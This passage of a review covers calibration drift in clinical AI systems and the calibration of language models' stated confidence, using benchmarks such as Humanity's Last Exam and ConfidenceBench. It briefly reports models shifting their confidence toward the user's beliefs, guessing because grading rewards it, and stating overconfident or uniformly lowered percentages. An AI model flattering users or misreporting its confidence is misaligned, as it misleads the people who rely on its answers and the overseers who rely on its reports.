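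The same problem occurs with other kinds of medical image. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* (2023) reports that a system's original thresholds would have been clinically unacceptable at new hospitals. Even within one hospital, a change in the scanning sequence required an adjustment. In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (2025), a model estimated a genetic test score from tissue slides. Its estimates varied between patient groups, although the true scores were distributed similarly.

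### Four hospital systems followed over time

Drift can also happen after a successful start. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Three used health records or laboratory results. The fourth, System D, used measurements from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

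Kopanitsa measured calibration by its intercept $a$ and slope $b$, which medical researchers often report instead of ECE. If $p$ is the predicted risk and $q$ is how often the outcome occurs, they come from fitting

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The table compares each system before installation and in the period that began six months after installation.

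| System | AUC: before | AUC: after | Slope: before | Slope: after | Intercept: before | Intercept: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.01 | −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

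If the intercept and slope come from a single fit, about 65% of patients to whom System A gave an 80% risk deteriorated, as did about 12% of those to whom it gave a 9% risk. For System D, about 74% of patients given an 80% risk deteriorated.

In the first six months, System A's slope fell to 0.88 while its AUC was almost unchanged at 0.81. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than ranking. There is good evidence for this in the two systems that used acute care records, but not in the imaging system, System D. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, and the fall in its slope, from 1.03 to 0.95, was within the margin of error. Its larger problem was that it ranked patients less well, which recalibration can't repair.

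Calibration worsened most when more of the models' inputs were missing or late, for example because laboratory results were still pending. Changes in patients' demographics had little association with the decline. System D's decline was most strongly associated with changes in which inputs were available. These are correlations from one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so other researchers can't check the results against what is known about each product.

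### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, which sells health-record software, released a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several independent studies then found that it ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. One cause was how Epic had labeled sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article about one of these studies, a researcher explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's probabilities could therefore match how often Epic's labels recorded sepsis but not how often doctors would diagnose it.

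Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's in all four systems. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory.

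The results from Wong and colleagues show that a threshold from one hospital can fail at another, but not necessarily that the model was miscalibrated. If sepsis is harder to predict at one hospital, even a calibrated model will give lower risks to the patients there who develop it. Wong and colleagues did plot calibration at each site, but their main results are about ranking and alerts.

### Labels that arrive late, and labels that the system changes

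The labels for Kopanitsa's four systems took between one day and eight weeks to arrive. In breast screening, they can take years. Kelly and colleagues also studied 115,973 past examinations and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, the original screening found 876, the next screening found 789, and 336 were diagnosed between the two. The system flagged 91% of the cancers found at the original screening, but 54% of all 2,001. If a program's probabilities were calibrated to the cancers found at the original screening, they would add up to less than half the number diagnosed within 39 months.

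The early labels are also a biased sample. A woman recalled after screening may have a biopsy within weeks, but a missed cancer stays unlabelled until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it.

Doctors who act on a system's prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. The model then appears to overestimate the risk by 20 percentage points. If the hospital recalibrates it to 20% and sends alerts only above 30%, later patients like these will not get an alert, and 40 in every 100 will deteriorate again.

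Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture of a body fluid. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which helps produce the label the model predicted. The effect was probably small in their study, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

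### When ECE hides the errors that matter

Operators usually choose a threshold based on staff capacity as well as patients' needs. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026), for example, researchers set the threshold of a risk model called Mirai to flag the top 10% of local scores, based on what the clinic could handle. Once the threshold is set, only calibration near and above it affects what happens to patients, but ECE averages over all predictions.

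Suppose a hospital accepts a classifier's answer without review if its confidence is at least 95%, and sends all other scans to a doctor. Then a new scanner arrives. For 10,000 scans, the results are:

| Scans | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy: old scanner | Accuracy: new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 4,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Sent to a doctor | 6,000 | 75% | 70% | 70% |

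If each row is one bin, the ECE rises only from 3.0 to 3.4 points, but the number of wrong answers that no doctor sees doubles from 40 to 80.

If the hospital learns the right answer only for scans that a doctor reviews, it will measure 70% accuracy with both scanners and miss the change. To detect it, the hospital would also have to check some of the accepted answers. A random sample of 400 would contain about four errors with the old scanner and eight with the new one. That sample is too small for a reliable test, since about 45% of such samples from the new scanner would contain seven errors or fewer.

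A hospital that only needs a yes or no doesn't have to rely on the model's probabilities. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) notes that an uncalibrated model is still usable at a fixed threshold if researchers have established its error rates at that threshold on outside data. But those error rates can change with the scanner, as the mammography programs show.

### Monitoring and refitting

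Because labels arrive late, much monitoring relies on data available immediately. Hospitals can track missing inputs, the share of patients flagged and the distribution of scores. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes research on control charts that add up small deviations from a reference value and raise an alarm when the total becomes too large.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, corrected the scores without labels. Their method replaces each score from a new scanner with the score of the same rank on the old one, so the top 10% on the new scanner get the scores of the top 10% on the old. In simulations with mammograms, 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough to restore the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.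 However, the method assumes that the two groups of patients are alike. If cancer were twice as common at a new site, matching the scores would hide the difference. Resetting a threshold by its recall rate carries the same risk.

Some developers recalibrate a system before it is used. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (2023) describes a system that looks for a genetic feature of bowel tumours in tissue slides. Its developers adjust the threshold to each laboratory's way of preparing and scanning slides, aiming to catch 93% to 97% of cases.

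Once labels are available, the usual advice is to try the smallest correction first. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) recommends re-estimating the intercept and slope, and retraining part or all of the model only if that fails. For binary outcomes, changing the slope is the same as temperature scaling, so System A's slope of 0.71 corresponds to a temperature of about 1.4. Changing the intercept adds a constant to every logit, just as correcting for a new prevalence does.

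Adjusting only a model's intercept may often be enough to recalibrate it. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) tested models on Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. The importance of many individual risk factors changed over the decade, but the models' calibration slopes stayed close to 1. Their main error was predicting too many deaths in the final period, which a new intercept could correct.

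These checks have no standard interval. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) suggests monthly or quarterly reviews, with automatic alerts in between. In a simulation of admissions to a children's emergency department, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) found an ECE of 3.1 points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. Few hospitals are likely to follow such a schedule, since most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic re-evaluation, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

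### How often researchers report calibration

Most studies of medical prediction models leave calibration out. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI models for sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery and found an explicit calibration analysis in nine. *Multivariable Prognostic Models for Age‐Related Macular Degeneration* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of models for an eye disease. Seven tested their models on outside patients but rarely reported calibration for them. None of the 20 reported recalibrating or updating a model. These reviews mostly cover models under development, so they don't show how often calibration is checked for systems in use.

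Imaging studies that report calibration on new patients often find large errors. In *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* (2026), the calibration slopes of several models were close to 1 on the training data but between 0.13 and 0.84 at a second hospital. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) tested Sybil, a model that estimates cancer risk from CT scans, on hospital patients. Sybil underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones. Many of these patients had scans with contrast dye, unlike the scans Sybil's developers used, but excluding those patients only slightly improved Sybil's ranking of patients by risk.

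The published cases don't show how often systems in use become miscalibrated. Few operators publish their records, and a failure in a widely sold product is more likely to become a paper than a year without problems. Developers may have an incentive not to publish failures, although Kelly's team included Google researchers and still reported that their threshold had failed. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients, staff and record-keeping, so comparing two of them rarely identifies the cause of a change. Running the old and new scanners side by side on similar patients would give a clearer answer if someone also collected the diagnoses.

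## Measurements on language models that answer open questions

An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 classes, and its answer is right if it matches the label. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that measuring calibration still requires only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Both are harder to obtain for free text.

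The probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens in order. This is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* gives 50% to "George Eliot", 25% to "Mary Ann Evans" (her real name), 15% to "It was George Eliot" and 10% to wrong answers. Its likeliest wording has a probability of 50%, although 90% of its probability is on the right answer. Long answers make this worse. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each has a total probability of only 36%. Researchers often take the geometric mean per token instead, here 95%, which lets them compare answers of different lengths but isn't the chance that the answer is right.

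Measuring calibration requires judging whether each answer is correct. This is easy when a program can check a number or run a piece of code. For free-form answers, another language model often compares the answer with a reference, and its mistakes distort the measured calibration just as wrong labels do on ImageNet. There is no agreed way to judge whether an essay with nine true claims and one false one counts as correct.

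Chatbots also have no obvious source for a calibration set. ImageNet researchers could get one by randomly splitting a single pool of images. A chatbot's users may ask about tax law, poetry or a bug in their code, and a benchmark covers only the questions someone selected. That selection can determine whether a study finds overconfidence or underconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones.

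### Where the confidence comes from

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. The results are the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence, and they measure how likely the model is to choose each option relative to the others. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

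A model can also write its confidence as a percentage next to its answer. This works for any question, and users can see it, but the percentage is generated text and changes with the wording of the request.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets 100%.

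A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It measures how much information about correctness those activations contain, but it needs answers already labelled right or wrong and may fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. A judge is a second language model that reads the answer and estimates the probability that it is right. Its estimate depends on the judge's abilities as well as the quality of the answer.

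These confidences can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated percentages, or the reverse.

### What training on human feedback changes

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text (pretraining). Developers then train them to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the later training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI documented this effect in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

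A simple calculation suggests why. Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, so if an option is right 70% of the time, the best probability for it is 70%. Now suppose that training instead rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and that the only other option is right the remaining 30% of the time. If the model picks the first option with probability $p$, its expected reward is

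$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 100\%$. Real feedback training also limits how far the model moves from its pretrained version, and people reward more than correctness, so the effect needn't be this extreme.

This explains damage to the token probabilities, but other kinds of confidence may not be affected equally. Models trained to follow instructions sometimes state percentages that are better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, these models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, and feedback training can lead them to shift their confidence towards what the user believes.

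It is hard to know how large the effect is in current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

### Current models on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* is the longest public record of stated confidence. The exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and about three quarters of them call for short written answers. Each model answers and states its confidence as a percentage. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE with the same bins.

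The errors have fallen as accuracy has risen, but some of that fall follows automatically from the higher accuracy. A model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have an error equal to its share of wrong answers, so it would seem better calibrated if it answered more questions correctly. The last column of the table gives that share. Texas A&M (2026) and the University of Sydney (2026) report accuracies for GPT-4o and GPT-5 that match the first two rows. The other rows are the top three entries in autumn 2026.

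| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third place | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The most accurate model was only slightly better calibrated than one that reported 100% confidence in every answer. The second and third had almost the same accuracy but very different calibration errors. In August 2025, an earlier version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard already listed a model with an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34 points, which is lower than the error of the most accurate model a year later. Calibration on this exam has improved overall, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

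A model can also get a low calibration error by stating lower percentages throughout. Scale AI found that this was why OpenAI's o3 had a lower error than other models, and saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy.

Models look more overconfident on the exam than they would on ordinary questions, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a common classifier got wrong, has the same bias. Some of the exam's official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a review in which experts, aided by language models, confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and could not settle 689. The table shows results on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, with the error in points.

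| Model | Accuracy: original | Error: original | Accuracy: corrected | Error: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

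The corrections lowered every model's error by 7 to 10 points, so part of the apparent overconfidence came from right answers being marked wrong. Some right answers may still be marked wrong, because the corrected version includes the unsettled questions. But the reviewers used leading models' answers to find and repair faulty questions, which may have biased the new answers towards those models.

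### A smaller test scored with the Brier score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage, three times per question.

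Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, so newer models were not always better than older ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a model with that accuracy would score 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its actual score was 0.04 better. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of about 70%. Stating 70% every time would have scored 0.21, so the volunteer's confidences were far more informative than the nearly equal scores suggest. This result comes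 from only one person, though.

### Does grading reward guessing?

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual way of grading language models encourages them to make things up. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount the argument, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who train and select models for high scores get models that guess.

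The proposed remedy is to grade a confident error below an "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $w$ points and "I don't know" earns 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns

$$p - (1-p)w$$

on average. This is positive only if $p$ is above $w/(1+w)$. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing pays only above 75%.

The argument describes the incentive correctly, but it concerns whether a model should answer, not whether the model is calibrated. A model could guess on every question and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached a suitably low percentage to each guess. Accuracy grading neither rewards nor penalizes giving those percentages. The Claude models in *ConfidenceBench* almost never declined to answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

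Other evidence fits the argument better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason step by step can make them worse at declining to answer. The argument would predict this, since such training often rewards correct final answers, but the finding doesn't show that the grading was the cause.

A penalty also shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that benchmarks report accuracy together with a calibration score, which uses the whole range of confidence percentages. The two proposals are compatible.

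### Correcting the confidence of judges

A judge's probability may determine whether a person reviews an answer. Afrin and Shihab found that importance weighting did not help their judges on real tasks. In September 2026, they also tested how well simpler corrections carry over from one task to another. Their audit covered 13 judges, answers from two small models, and eight tasks. They counted each combination of judge, answering model, old task and new task as one transfer, for a total of 1,176.

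The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small judges. Platt scaling fits an intercept as well as a slope, so, unlike temperature scaling, it can raise or lower all the probabilities together.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
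| Temperature, fitted on all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Using sixteen labels from the new task gave the best result, although the margins of error for the three temperature methods overlap heavily. The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but a judge that answered 50% every time would score 0.25. These judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of the gain probably came from making them less confident in all their judgments.

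Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another did more harm to stronger judges. For four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score by 0.052, from 0.232, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount. The audit included only one leading model and 40 questions per task, so the trend is tentative.

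Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks could predict a bad transfer. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 on answers from the second model. Measuring the difference requires labels from the new task, and someone who has those labels can use them to fit the correction directly.

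### Video questions with most of the frames removed

A model's confidence should fall when it has less evidence. Ortiz tested this in January 2026 (*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*) with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 five-choice questions about short videos. Ortiz first gave the model up to 18 frames from each video, then only six.

With six frames instead of all of them, the model's accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6% and its average confidence fell from 81.8% to 78.6%, so its overconfidence rose by less than a point. Among answers with a confidence above 71%, the error rate was 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six. The median stated confidence stayed at 90%, and Ortiz concludes that the confidence does not track how much evidence the model has. But many of the questions were evidently answerable from a few frames, and the model had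 no reason to become less confident on those.

Two of the more detailed results support Ortiz's concern. In a separate run that used the probabilities of the five options, the model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with only the first half of each video, but its average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%, so its overconfidence nearly doubled, to 9 points. The other result concerns questions about what is visible in the video. With six frames, the model still gave 81 of 100 answers a stated confidence above 71%, but 70 of them were right, compared with 75 before. Su and colleagues found the same pattern, on a much larger scale, in image classifiers tested on new subtypes of familiar categories. The video study covers one model and a few hundred questions, so it can't show how common the pattern is in language models.

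### Can a model predict its own success on long tasks?

Small errors in confidence can grow over a long task. If an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) must complete ten independent steps and assigns 95% confidence to each, its implied chance of completing the task is about 60%. If each step actually succeeds only 90% of the time, the true chance is about 35%, so overconfidence of 5 points per step becomes about 25 points for the whole task.

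In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on research mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems, most because they were already solved or had no clear true-or-false answer.

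Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. Its forecasts implied about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 51 points. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising partial argument as nearly a proof. For example, it gave a 90% forecast for a problem that reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

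The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that had forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70 problems. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one 71% of the time, though with only nine successes this figure could easily be off by 20 points.

Letting the model pick its own problems does not explain its overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts would be right about 60% of the time whichever forecasts it kept. But because of this selection, the study provides no evidence about forecasts below 50%. The attempts also had no fixed budget, so more time might have produced more solutions. Forecasts on routine work, such as programming tasks, could be much better.

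### Which ImageNet lessons carry over

Of the findings on image classifiers, the case for using labels from the new setting applies best to language models. Sixteen labels were enough to improve most judges, just as a few hundred labelled photographs can reveal a classifier's average overconfidence. The difference between ranking and calibration also applies. The mathematical forecasts ranked problems fairly well but were far too high, much as Google's mammography system still ranked scans well after its threshold had stopped working.

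The success of temperature scaling on ImageNet does not carry over to chatbots in the same way, because it depended on calibration and test images having the same mix of easy and hard cases. A chatbot's mix of questions can change from one user to the next, so a correction fitted on a hard exam could leave the model badly underconfident on everyday questions.

Correcting the percentage a language model gives also leaves the rest of its answer unchanged. An image classifier's confidence is a separate number, which a hospital can adjust before anyone sees it. A language model also conveys confidence through its choice of words, and a reader may trust a firmly worded paragraph even if the percentage after it is low.
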